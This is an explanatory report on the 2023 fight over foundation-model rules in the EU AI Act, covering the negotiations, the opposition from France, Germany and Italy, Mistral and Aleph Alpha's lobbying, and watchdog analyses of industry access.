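# European Consumer Groups, Lobbying Watchdogs and AI Safety Organisations in the Fight over the EU AI Act's Foundation-Model Rules

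## What was the fight about, and who took part?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. In autumn 2023, when negotiations were nearly over, a dispute about foundation models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT, threatened to block the law. The dispute was over whether the law should bind the companies that develop these models or only the firms that use them for a particular purpose. In November, France, Germany and Italy asked for codes of conduct, initially without sanctions, instead of binding rules. Consumer associations, lobbying watchdogs, digital-rights groups and organisations worried about the dangers of advanced AI all argued for binding rules, for reasons that only partly overlapped.

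### How an EU law is made

The Commission drafts a proposal. The directly elected Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, then each amend it. Both must approve an identical text for it to become law, according to the European Parliament's description of the procedure. Inside the Council, a working party of national experts goes through the technical detail and the member states' ambassadors handle the political disputes, according to the Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure*. The governments may then publish a common position, called a "general approach", before Parliament votes on its own position.

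Parliament and Council usually agree on an identical text in trilogues, closed meetings between representatives of Parliament, Council and Commission, rather than by sending drafts back and forth. The EU treaties do not mention trilogues, which grew out of informal habit in the 1990s. Del Monte (2025), in *Understanding trilogue*, a briefing from Parliament's research service, counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 term. Parliament's team consists of the rapporteur (the member responsible for steering the law through the house), the chair or a vice-chair of the committee, and a "shadow" rapporteur from each political group that wants one there. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency, which was Spain in the second half of 2023, negotiates for the governments. The Commission's official role is to mediate.

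The negotiators work from a table with three columns for the institutions' positions and a fourth for the compromise, which changes from meeting to meeting. Much of the work happens between the political sessions. Before the fourth political trilogue on the AI Act, on 24 October 2023, officials held four technical meetings with Parliament, and Spain consulted the other governments between 4 and 12 October, according to a presidency paper from the Council of the EU (2023).

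Outsiders see little of the talks. Parliament's negotiators must report back to their committee after each meeting, but Del Monte notes that Parliament's rules do not provide for publishing the content of the talks. The final vote offers little chance to change the text, because although members may still table amendments to a provisional deal, any that pass would force a new negotiation with the Council. A group that wants to change the wording therefore has to reach the negotiators, or the governments instructing them, during the talks.

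### Models without a purpose

Researchers at Stanford University introduced the term "foundation model" in 2021 for models trained on broad data that can be adapted to many different tasks. A typical example is GPT-4, the OpenAI model at the centre of attention in 2023. OpenAI first trained it on enormous amounts of text, then adjusted it using human ratings of its answers. It can translate, summarise and write computer code, though it was not built specifically for any of these tasks. *General-purpose artificial intelligence* (Madiega, 2023), another note from Parliament's research service, describes such models as infrastructure on which other companies build services to sell, either by using a software interface or by downloading models that developers have released openly.

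The final law uses "general-purpose AI model", or GPAI model, to mean much the same thing as "foundation model". A Commission draft of 19 November 2023 made the change. The core of the definition, as quoted in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024), is that a GPAI model has "significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be integrated into many downstream systems or applications. The Act separates the model from the GPAI *system* that a company builds on it, so GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

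Foundation models were awkward for the AI Act because the Commission had designed it to regulate uses of AI. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four levels of risk. The law bans some practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications and credit scoring, only under strict requirements. Limited-risk uses carry transparency duties, and the remaining uses carry no specific duties.

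The scheme comes from product-safety law, where requirements depend on a product's "intended purpose". *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) gives the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics laid in the ground for reinforcement and drainage. Fabrics meant for roads and fabrics meant for dams must meet different European standards, and the manufacturer can comply because it knows where the fabric will be used. In the 2021 proposal, an AI system's intended purpose helped determine whether it counted as high-risk, and then how its provider should test it, how accurate it had to be and what data were suitable for it. A foundation model has no intended purpose on which to base these decisions. The problem already existed when the Commission published its proposal, since OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier, in June 2020.

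A bank might buy access to a foundation model and turn it into a chatbot for its customers. If the chatbot only explains card fees, the 2021 proposal requires little more than telling customers that they are talking to a machine. But using it to assess who should get a loan is credit scoring, a high-risk use, so someone has to show that the training data were appropriate for the people being scored, that the system is accurate enough and that its documentation is complete. If that duty falls on the bank, it will struggle to comply, because it did not choose the training data, probably cannot see them, and cannot repair a bias deep in the model. Every other firm that has bought the same model faces the same task.

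Placing duties on foundation-model developers would assign them to the firms that have the relevant information. Stanford CRFM (2023), a research centre on foundation models, called it "myopic" to put every burden on downstream firms, partly because developers often have the bargaining power to dictate the contract. *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), an essay on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, argued that exempting developers would shift compliance and liability costs to thousands of smaller companies and public agencies. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small and medium-sized technology firms, also wanted requirements on foundation models, according to Stanford CRFM.

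Minutes cited in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* show that Microsoft told the Commission in March 2023 that regulation should address the risk of applications and not the technology. This position suited Microsoft, but it had a real basis, because a developer does not know whether a bank will use its model to explain card fees or to refuse mortgages. Boine and Rolnick, who favoured regulating these models, accepted that a developer could not meet the existing high-risk requirements, since those depend on the setting and on the people affected. Lawmakers therefore could not simply transfer the bank's duties to the developer. If developers were to have binding duties, lawmakers had to write new ones that made sense before anyone knew how the model would be used.

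### From the 2021 proposal to the tiers of October 2023

The Commission's original text contained no provisions on general-purpose AI. The Council made the first attempt to fill the gap in November 2021, under Slovenia's presidency. Its draft favoured developers, since putting a general-purpose system on the market would not by itself trigger any obligation, and whoever used it for a high-risk purpose would count as its provider. In May 2022, under France's presidency, the Council proposed a tougher draft. Providers of general-purpose systems that might serve high-risk uses would have to meet most of the high-risk requirements, unless they had explicitly excluded such uses in their instructions. Boine and Rolnick expected providers to simply write the exclusion into their terms. Eighteen months after this draft, France's position had changed.

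The Council of the EU's final position, the *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), postponed the decision by applying certain high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI only once the Commission had specified how in a later implementing act, after a consultation and a detailed impact assessment. The governments had a final compromise text in November 2022, days before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and ministers formally adopted it on 6 December. By January 2023, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

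Parliament was the institution that could still react, because it had not yet settled its position. In March 2023 its two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that generate complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Members on the right objected that this would cover many harmless activities. Parliament instead left foundation models out of the high-risk class and gave their providers separate duties in a new Article 28b. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary records the June 2023 vote as 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions.

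Article 28b covered every foundation model, whether its provider sold it alone, built it into a product or gave it away under an open-source licence. KEI's *New EU AI legislation* reproduces the wording from the committee report that went to the vote. Before putting a model on the market, the provider had to:

- identify and reduce reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, using methods such as the involvement of independent experts, and document the risks that remained;
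- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity throughout the model's life, and test for them, again with independent experts;
- reduce energy use and waste;
- write technical documentation and instructions clear enough for downstream providers to meet their own obligations;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

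Providers of generative models, which produce text, images, audio or video, also had to make sure people knew they were dealing with an AI system, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

The documentation duty would have mattered most to the bank in the example. The bank would still have been responsible for its loan decisions, but the developer would have had to give it information that it could otherwise only have requested. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights nonetheless thought Parliament's text was much narrower than its earlier work on general-purpose systems. Companies criticised the text as too burdensome, and several governments thought it was too broad.

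The compromise that emerged in October 2023 was a tiered approach: light duties for all foundation models and stricter ones for the most capable. TIME cited a Parliament official who said that the Commission had proposed it in response to the Council's concerns. It did so orally, at a trilogue on 2 and 3 October, according to a newsletter report relayed in Open Future's *Commission proposes a “two tier compromise solution” for foundation models* (2023). Spain then worked the idea into a paper for the trilogue of 24 October. An industry statement of the same day, the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), describes three tiers:

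| Tier | Covers | Measured by | Main additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All foundation models | No threshold | Documentation, internal red-teaming, benchmark tests |
| 2 | "Very capable" foundation models | Computing power | Further duties, including red-teaming by vetted outsiders |
| 3 | Widely used general-purpose systems | Number of registered users | Further duties because of scale |

Red-teaming means attacking a model to find out how it fails. The third tier covered systems rather than models, which is probably why some accounts of the period describe two tiers and others three. The Future Society, a policy organisation, estimated that about ten providers would fall into the "very capable" class, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon.

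Which models should face stricter rules was disputed from the start. In a position paper for the governments, Google (2023) discussed the difficulty of using size as a proxy for risk. The European AI Forum, writing with the German developer Aleph Alpha and two smaller companies, rejected computing power as a measure because it indicates how large a model is, not how dangerous. They proposed sorting models by openness. Developers who published their model and its risk documentation would have no further duties, while closed models would face external red-teaming before release and independent audits afterwards. In late October, Aleph Alpha thus still endorsed mandatory external checks for closed models, though it soon became one of the best-known opponents of binding rules.

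After the meeting of 24 October, a deal on tiered rules looked likely. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) believed that Parliament had given up on uniform duties for all foundation models. On 5 November, Spain circulated a draft that imposed transparency duties on every provider and required registration, a systemic-risk assessment and audits for the most powerful models. The Council and Parliament had not yet agreed on the criteria for "most powerful". The Council wanted the Commission to set them within 18 months of the law taking effect, while Parliament wanted them in the law itself. On 9 November, objections from France, Germany and Italy halted the talks.

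### The groups

Ten organisations appear repeatedly in what followed, and they differ a good deal in size and in whom they can claim to speak for.

The European Consumer Organisation, known by its French initials BEUC, is the Brussels umbrella group for more than forty national consumer associations from over thirty countries, including large associations in France, Germany and Italy. It lobbies on many issues, from food labels to bank charges, and AI was one of them.

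Three of the groups are lobbying watchdogs, which investigate corporate influence on politics. Corporate Europe Observatory, founded in 1997, has a small team of researchers and campaigners who focus on the EU institutions. LobbyControl, based in Cologne, has done similar work on German and EU politics since 2005 and relies largely on donations and membership fees. The Observatoire des Multinationales in Paris is closer to a small newsroom and investigates the conduct of large, mainly French, companies. None of the three was founded to work on AI, and they took up the AI Act because of the lobbying around it.

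European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of around fifty NGOs, has defended privacy and other fundamental rights online since 2002. Much of its work on the AI Act concerned police use of facial recognition, migration control and the rules for high-risk systems, and it took up foundation models later. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with offices in Berlin and Zurich, studies how automated decisions affect people, for example in hiring or welfare.

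The remaining four are safety organisations, concerned mainly with severe or large-scale harm from advanced AI. The Future of Life Institute, founded in the United States in 2014, is the best known and has by far the most money. In March 2023 it published the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and that same month Madiega listed it among those asking for the Act to cover general-purpose AI. The Future Society, also founded in 2014, is a smaller non-profit that works on AI governance in Europe and the United States. KIRA, a Berlin think tank on the risks and impacts of AI, was new in 2023 and had only a handful of staff. Pour Demain is a small Swiss think tank that follows AI policy in Bern and Brussels and also works on biosecurity.

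## Why did France, Germany and Italy oppose binding rules?

The three governments argued that the danger of AI comes from how people use it, so the law should regulate uses and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct. They also wanted European companies to compete with OpenAI and Google. Two such companies, Mistral AI in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had close contact with the French and German governments in the months before the dispute. Italy had no company as prominent, and its reasons are harder to trace.

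### From the breakdown to the Commission's compromise

France, Germany and Italy came out against any rules for foundation models on Thursday 9 November 2023, in the Telecommunications Working Party, the Council's expert group for the AI Act. Their objection covered the tiered rules that Spain had proposed in writing four days earlier. Parliament has no seat in that group, but its negotiators met the Spanish presidency the next day for technical talks on the same subject. Table.Media reported that Parliament's negotiators left that meeting together because Spain no longer had a clear mandate. Taylor Wessing, which describes the two meetings as one, says they left two hours early.

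Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German MEP Axel Voss, was one of those who left. In IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Zenner recalled giving the law a chance of "maybe 0% or 10%" that Friday. By the following Wednesday, he again put its chances at 50%.

Three governments out of 27 could stop the talks because of the Council's voting rules. Four states can block a decision if they represent at least 35% of the EU's population (Katzemich, Eschmann and Eberhardt, *EU-Lobbyreport 2024*, 2024). France, Germany and Italy together have almost half the population, so they needed only one more ally. Spain began negotiating with them directly.

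On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint non-paper, which a Parliament official called "a declaration of war", according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). On 15 November, Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, had already raised the option of removing foundation models from the text and leaving them to a future AI body and later implementing acts. He added that Parliament did not want to delegate the matter, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*.

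The Commission produced its own compromise on 19 November, which kept the tiers but softened the duties. The Commission also borrowed the non-paper's main instrument, a standard information sheet called a model card.

| Text | All models | Most capable models | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain's draft, 5 November | Technical documentation, proof of compliance with copyright law | Registration, systemic-risk assessment, audits | Binding duties |
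| Non-paper, 18 November | Model card | No separate tier | Code of conduct, no sanctions at first |
| Commission's compromise, 19 November | Documentation through model cards | Extra monitoring for models with systemic risk, measured at first by computing power | Binding duties, with non-binding codes of practice as guidance |

National experts discussed foundation models on 21 November and met again two days later to try to agree on a position, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November*. Negotiators from the three institutions also met on 21 November. They reached no agreement but worked from the Commission's text from then on.

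### What the non-paper proposed

France, Germany and Italy's *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) accepted regulation of general-purpose systems but not of the models beneath them. Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023) pointed out that the law would therefore have covered ChatGPT but not GPT-4.

The three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for the models themselves, drawing on principles that the G7 countries had agreed that autumn. The mandatory part was a model card, which every developer would have to publish, covering what users need to know about how the model works, what it can do and where it fails. The governments' examples of what a card could include came from existing industry practice and were the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training),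 the intended use, the results of bias studies, and red-teaming for security. The cards had to address "some level of transparency and security", but the governments set no minimum for any of these items.

If a developer published a model card that left out its bias tests, a company building on the model could report the omission to a new AI governance body, which would make the suspected breach public. The developer would face no penalty if it still did nothing. The EU could set up a system of sanctions only after an observation period, and only if developers had repeatedly failed to correct breaches of the transparency requirements. It would first have to analyse the failures and assess the impact of penalties. The non-paper set no length for the observation period and provided no sanctions against a developer that accurately described a dangerous model.

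The three governments also rejected a "two-tier approach", which put them at odds with Spain's draft and with the Commission. Like Parliament in its original position, they wanted to treat every model the same, but with much lighter duties than Parliament had proposed.

### The arguments and the replies

The argument for regulating uses rather than models was that a model becomes dangerous only when someone puts it to a risky use, such as deciding on loans, and the AI Act already covered those uses. On this view, duties on the model itself would add a second layer of regulation that also covered its harmless uses. Volker Wissing, Germany's digital minister, wanted to regulate "the applications and not the technology" so that Germany could play in the "top AI league". Cédric O, the former French minister who became Mistral's lobbyist, was still making the same case in 2026, arguing that no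 law regulates hammers but the law forbids hitting people with them.

The comparison is weak because a bank that builds its loan system on a foundation model cannot inspect the model the way a buyer can inspect a hammer. Just before the last round of talks in December 2023, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance warned in *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* that if large model developers escaped regulation, they would shift responsibility for compliance to the smaller firms using their models. The Alliance wanted independent bodies to check the largest models before smaller firms built on them.

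The Alliance only partly agreed with Parliament. It welcomed deregulation for start-ups and medium-sized firms that develop foundation models, and its president, Oliver Grün, wanted rules only for models that "dominate the market". It suggested identifying these models by a combination of computing power, end-user numbers and business-customer numbers, modelled on the EU's Digital Markets Act. The three governments had rejected this kind of split between models.

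Some of the governments' own supporters also doubted that a voluntary arrangement would give downstream firms enough information. The German AI Association (2023), which represents more than 400 companies, including Aleph Alpha, endorsed the focus on applications. But most of its members use models rather than develop them, and it wanted developers to have obligations towards downstream providers. It argued that weak documentation duties could themselves harm European competitiveness by driving customers from European developers to American ones. Customers who cannot judge a model's legal risks will prefer a supplier that promises to cover their liability, and only the richest developers can afford such promises.

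The three governments partly conceded that models themselves needed scrutiny, since the model cards they proposed included bias studies and security tests, which concern the model and not any particular use. The remaining dispute was over whether a public authority could compel developers to do this work and punish those who did it badly.

The objection to "un-tested norms" was stronger. In 2023 there was no agreed way to measure whether a foundation model was safe, and a law that prescribed one might have locked in a bad method for years. Bruegel's *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* welcomed Parliament's proposed duties but found them short on detail and heavily dependent on standards and guidelines that did not yet exist. This uncertainty is a good reason to leave technical methods to later standards, but a weaker reason to suspend all penalties,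 because a regulator can check whether a developer has supplied documentation without first settling how to measure danger. Voss replied that even minimum standards for self-regulation would have to cover transparency, cybersecurity and information duties, "which is exactly what we ask for in the AI Act".

Industry associations made a related argument for technology neutrality, the principle that a law should not single out one kind of technology. On 23 November, 33 industry representatives signed DIGITALEUROPE's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), which backed the three governments and objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable". Four days later, in a letter published by DOT Europe, six associations of European and international technology companies added that the proposed criteria had no clear link to risk. Their criticism of the tiers was reasonable,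 since computing power is at best a rough guide to what a model can do. Yet the six associations also asked for the law to formalise the exchange of information between model developers and the firms using their models, which would itself be a rule about models.

Another argument was that if the rules bound only the large, mostly American developers, customers might regard small European ones as less safe and buy elsewhere. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), a Reuters report, attributes this reasoning to the three governments, though it does not appear in the text of the non-paper. Reuters also presented it as an answer to Parliament's June position, but that position covered every foundation model, so the argument fits the October tiers better. It is a fair objection to those tiers, because passing a safety check can help a company sell its model. But it supports equal rules for all developers,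 not rules without penalties, since customers who worry about an unchecked model would have little reason to trust a code that nobody enforces.

These arguments reflected a fear that compliance would keep European developers from catching up. DIGITALEUROPE's signatories wrote that a firm with 50 employees could face costs of well over €300,000 to put a single AI-enabled product on the market. That figure comes from a study for the Commission's impact assessment and covers companies that make products, so it is weak evidence about the cost of rules for foundation models. If anything, it strengthens the DIGITAL SME Alliance's case for shifting compliance work to the models' developers.

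### Mistral and the French government

Mistral was six months old when the talks broke down. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the French National Assembly in 2026 that he and two fellow researchers had founded it on 28 April 2023 to counter an emerging oligopoly of American firms. By early July 2023, Mistral's representatives had met Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department.

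Much of what is known about the company's access comes from "Trojan horses", an investigation that Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) published just before Parliament's final vote in March 2024. It drew on parallel research by the Observatoire des Multinationales and LobbyControl. The watchdogs concluded that the two start-ups had used their access to the French and German governments to weaken the law, and that this benefited the large American companies.

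Mistral's best connection was Cédric O. He had advised President Emmanuel Macron and the prime minister on the digital economy, then served as secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. Eleven months later he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting company, and he advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024. He also helped start an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness. He and Mensch sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI, alongside representatives of Meta and Google.

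According to Corporate Europe Observatory, France's transparency authority had barred O from lobbying former government colleagues and from holding shares in technology companies after he left office. The group considers his role at Mistral a conflict of interest and notes that French senators criticised it, but it cites no ruling that he broke the conditions. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, argued with O about the matter on X in November 2023.

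The watchdogs also cite a remark that O made in New York in 2022, while still in office: "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation." He was prepared to accept that this would mean different rules in Europe and the United States. The following year he campaigned against rules for foundation models. Questioned under oath in May 2026, O said his views had not moved "d'un iota", according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He said that the provisions he opposed had entered the text only in September 2023, and that ChatGPT did not exist when he was a minister.

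His defence is partly convincing, because a general call for AI regulation in 2022 does not commit anyone to rules based on a model's computing power. At the hearing O also still favoured strict rules for risky uses, including AI products for children, the market his new company operates in. His dates are less convincing. Parliament had adopted its duties for foundation models three months before the date he gave, and France's Council presidency had proposed strict rules for general-purpose systems in May 2022. O was digital affairs minister for most of that presidency. France's position on regulating general-purpose AI certainly changed, whatever O's private view was.

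Macron invited representatives of Mistral and Dust, another French AI start-up, to the dinner at the Elysée Palace. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. This shows that the president listened to founders and acted quickly. But the passage quoted in the investigation does not identify the announcement or mention the AI Act, so the link between the dinner and France's position in November is the watchdogs' inference.

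### Aleph Alpha and the German government

The German evidence is more systematic. Between June and November 2023, Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries, including Chancellor Olaf Scholz, the economy minister Robert Habeck and Wissing. In August its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat at Meseberg, where he met the entire government. LobbyControl obtained papers in which the company insisted that the law should regulate applications, not models. Germany later defended this position in Brussels.

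The Bundestag lobby register (2023) shows that by August Aleph Alpha had openly named the AI Act as a target of its lobbying. It also lists the company as a member of the German AI Association and of Bitkom, the digital industry association whose chief executive later signed DIGITALEUROPE's letter. The watchdogs complained about unequal access. In a joint statement with Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), Felix Duffy of LobbyControl accused the government of having "willingly opened its doors" to the company.

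The German government had its own reasons to support Aleph Alpha. In April 2023, before any of the 12 meetings, an internal memo in Habeck's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting wide media coverage. The government wanted a German success in AI, and Aleph Alpha was the obvious candidate. It had the backing of large German companies, including SAP and Bosch, and was about to announce a funding round worth some $500 million.

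### Italy

The company meetings and ministerial connections do not explain Italy's position. The "Trojan horses" investigation names no Italian counterpart to Mistral or Aleph Alpha, and early accounts treat Italy as a follower. IAPP attributes the November breakdown to France and Germany, while Euractiv says France began the opposition and then gained German and Italian support.

The clearest link between the three governments is industrial cooperation. In October 2023 their officials met technology companies to discuss working together on AI, and Habeck called there for "innovation-friendly regulation", including for general-purpose AI. Italy's government was thus part of an industrial project with the other two before it sided with them in the Council. The German and Italian governments were also due to discuss AI at talks in Berlin on 22 November, four days after the non-paper went out.

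Italian industry favoured the government's line. Anitec-Assinform, Italy's association of digital companies, signed DIGITALEUROPE's letter, but it did so five days after the non-paper and alongside associations from more than 20 other countries, so its signature does not show who persuaded whom. Italy may have cared most about staying close to its two largest partners, or it may have expected its manufacturers to benefit from cheaper access to models, but the published evidence does not settle the matter. Not all Italian politicians involved shared the government's view. Benifei, an Italian social democrat, defended binding rules on Parliament's behalf.

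### Company pressure or industrial policy?

Taylor Wessing wrote in November 2023 that the governments had turned against binding rules "under pressure from national AI companies". Several facts support this reading. France had taken a tougher line before Mistral existed, the companies' contacts with the French and German governments intensified while those governments were settling their positions, and Germany ended up defending the distinction Aleph Alpha had urged in its papers.

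That last resemblance is weaker evidence than it may seem. The Act had focused on uses from the start, and Microsoft was making the same argument before Mistral was founded, so a German official could have reached it without hearing it from a start-up. The economy ministry's memo and the October meeting also show governments looking for an AI industry to support. They stated this aim openly in the non-paper, writing that they wanted European companies to "carry our voice and values in the global race of AI".

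Lobbying and industrial policy probably reinforced each other. Governments that wanted national champions sought out the few companies that could become them, and those companies then told the governments which rules would hinder them. On this account, the governments already wanted to promote AI, and the start-ups influenced them by linking that aim to a specific demand, that the law not regulate models, when the Council had to decide. Small firms that would have to use the models had an interest in seeing them regulated, but no published record shows that these firms had comparable access to heads of government.

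The evidence that model rules threatened the champions is mixed. O conceded in 2026 that the eventual rules for the most powerful models were no problem for a company like Mistral, which had raised a lot of money. He worried instead about new and smaller developers, more of whom would cross the threshold as powerful models became easier to train. Bloomberg Law's *Aleph Alpha CEO Warns Big Tech May Use Dominance to Control AI* (2024) reports Andrulis's complaint in January 2024 that the Act risked diverting founders' energy into compliance. But a month earlier Aleph Alpha (2023) had "moderately" welcomed the political deal and credited late changes with preventing overregulation in some areas.

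### The Microsoft partnership

In late February 2024, less than three months after that deal, Mistral announced a partnership in which Microsoft would invest €15 million and offer Mistral's models through its cloud computing service. The sum was under 1% of Mistral's €2 billion valuation and far less than the $13 billion Microsoft had invested in OpenAI. Still, the partnership badly weakened the argument that exempting model developers would free Europe from dependence on American technology. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Jacobin for *Why Is Europe So Far Behind Silicon Valley?* that large technology companies were in a position to "co-opt or neutralize" potential challengers.

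The announcement also led Green MEPs to ask the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported that people involved in the talks on the Act had noticed the large American companies lobbying less towards the end, as Mistral was already doing it for them. In June 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that the negotiations with Mistral had taken "some months of work". *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that this period overlapped with Mistral's campaign against the rules.

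Mistral was presenting itself as Europe's independent alternative while negotiating with Microsoft, one of the companies it was supposed to challenge. Officials who heard its case had good reason to want to know about those negotiations. But nobody has shown that Microsoft asked Mistral to lobby, paid it to do so or coordinated its arguments, or that the French government knew of the negotiations. Both companies develop or sell foundation models and had their own reasons to oppose duties on them, so Microsoft could have benefited from Mistral's campaign without any arrangement between them.

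The partnership did not end Mistral's independence, and the company has remained the main European contender. By early 2025 its German and British rivals had faltered or stopped making major models, according to Fortune's *Mistral’s secret powerbroker keeps Europe’s AI hopes alive* (2025). One of them, Aleph Alpha, moved from developing frontier models to selling AI services to businesses, partly by adapting other companies' models (Bertuzzi, *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*, 2025). Germany had resisted duties for model developers on Aleph Alpha's behalf, but the company itself became partly a downstream user of such models. Mistral reached a valuation of €11.7 billion and still offers itself as the European alternative to American platforms (ActuIA, *EDF, BMW, Airbus*, 2026). Asked in 2026 what held such companies back, O criticised European regulation at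 length but put the shortage of investment capital first.

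## What did the lobbying watchdogs find, and how strong is their evidence?

Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies and trade associations held most of the recorded meetings on AI with EU lawmakers in 2023. It obtained papers in which Google, Microsoft and Meta asked governments for lighter duties on foundation models. This is good evidence of who had access and what they wanted. The group also blamed the lobbying for the reversal by France, Germany and Italy, which is much harder to prove.

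### How the researchers worked

The group published two investigations in 2023. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023) followed the Act from the Commission's proposal to the start of that year. "Byte by byte" came out in November, after the talks had broken down, and dealt mainly with foundation models.

Both investigations drew on the meetings that members of the European Parliament (MEPs) declare online. Parltrack, a project that collects Parliament's public records, copied the entries, which numbered 51,846 by 12 October 2023. The researchers counted a meeting as AI-related if its title or an accompanying field mentioned AI in any language. They then sorted the lobbyists into companies, trade associations, civil society, academia and public bodies.

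Anyone can repeat this method, and the group put its data online. But the results depend on how MEPs described their meetings. The method would miss a conversation about foundation models that an MEP logged as "digital policy", and would include a meeting about AI in hospitals even if nobody mentioned the Act.

The group used freedom-of-information requests to learn what lobbyists had asked for. Google and Microsoft had sent position papers to several member states, so a request to the Swedish government could reveal papers that other governments had also received. The Commission was slower to respond. On 25 May, Vranken (2023) asked three units of the Commission's digital department for records of their contacts with lobbyists that year, in a request on behalf of Corporate Europe Observatory titled *Meetings on the AI Act*. After the department missed its extended deadline of 7 July and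 did not answer two reminders, Vranken appealed on 27 September. The Commission sent 16 attachments only after 10 November, when the talks on foundation models had already collapsed.

### Who got the meetings

| | MEPs, up to mid-January 2023 | MEPs, 2023 up to 12 October | Senior Commission officials, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings on AI | 1,012 | 277 | 97 |
| With companies and trade associations | 565 (55.8%) | 185 (66.8%) | 84 (86.6%) |
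| With civil society | 130 (12.8%) | About one in ten | 12 (12.4%) |

The imbalance was greatest at the top of the Commission. Google reported ten meetings on AI with commissioners and their cabinets, two fewer than all civil society organisations combined. One meeting in 2023 was with academics or a research institute.

Consumer and rights groups had real access in Parliament. In the earlier count, BEUC had 18 meetings, second only to Google's 28 and ahead of Microsoft's 14. EDRi and AlgorithmWatch were also in the top ten. Access varied by party. According to Schyns, the centre-right European People's Party and the liberal Renew group accounted for 61% of industry's meetings but only 23% of civil society's.

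Corporate Europe Observatory presented the rise from 56% to two-thirds as an escalation, but the two counts are not quite comparable because the earlier one also included any meeting that mentioned Parliament's special committee on AI. Lobbying became intense in March 2023, when Benifei and Tudorache proposed treating systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs reported 67 meetings that month, including seven with the American Chamber of Commerce and four each with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. But 225 of the year's 277 meetings took place before Parliament's vote in June, so they are weak evidence about the autumn dispute.

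Corporate Europe Observatory later changed its figure for the Commission. Its December 2023 statement, *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, put industry's share of senior officials' meetings at 86% (84 of 97, rounded down). In March 2024, the group gave 78% for the same year, without a total or an explanation. A joint press release with LobbyControl and the Observatoire des Multinationales also gave 78%, but as the share of senior officials who had met industry rather than the share of meetings.

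The first count most likely stopped in the autumn, while the second covered the whole year. Industry's share would fall to 78% if, for example, officials had held another 30 meetings, half of them with industry. That would mean other groups gained access to the Commission as the dispute intensified. But the researchers may also have reclassified some lobbyists or corrected mistakes. The figure of 84 out of 97 is safer to quote because readers can see what it counts. In both counts, industry had more than three-quarters of the meetings.

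### What the companies asked for

The lobbying papers are stronger evidence than the meeting counts because they contain the companies' own words. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the negotiators' own four-column table. In the column where the negotiators recorded their compromise, Meta put its own wording for dozens of articles and sub-articles, with reasons. An official who agreed could have copied the text into a national position. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that rights groups, with far less money and staff, would struggle to produce anything similar.

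Microsoft asked for narrower but still substantial changes. It welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach" but asked lawmakers to delete Article 28b's references to independent experts. That deletion would have let a company do all the checking itself. Microsoft also wanted to exempt models that a company had not placed on the market.

The companies largely agreed on other points. Microsoft wanted the duty to tell people they were dealing with AI to cover only images, audio and video, and Google wanted to limit it to deep fakes. Either change would have exempted many text chatbots. Microsoft and Google opposed the duty to disclose copyrighted training material, and Meta also thought this duty did not belong in the Act. All three objected to having to report their models' environmental impact.

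Corporate Europe Observatory concluded from a Microsoft paper dated 13 October 2023 that the company had inside knowledge of the trilogue. In the paper, Microsoft asked lawmakers to focus "only on the most capable category of models", four days before the press reported that the negotiators were considering tiers.

Microsoft probably knew what was being discussed in the closed talks, though its source need not have been in the negotiating room. The Commission had suggested tiers in early October, and Spain had finished consulting the other governments only the day before the date on Microsoft's paper, so an official in any capital could have passed on the idea. The idea was also not entirely new, since Google had proposed in early September that the law cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Still, Microsoft could send governments a position suited to the talks before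 most NGOs could know what was under discussion.

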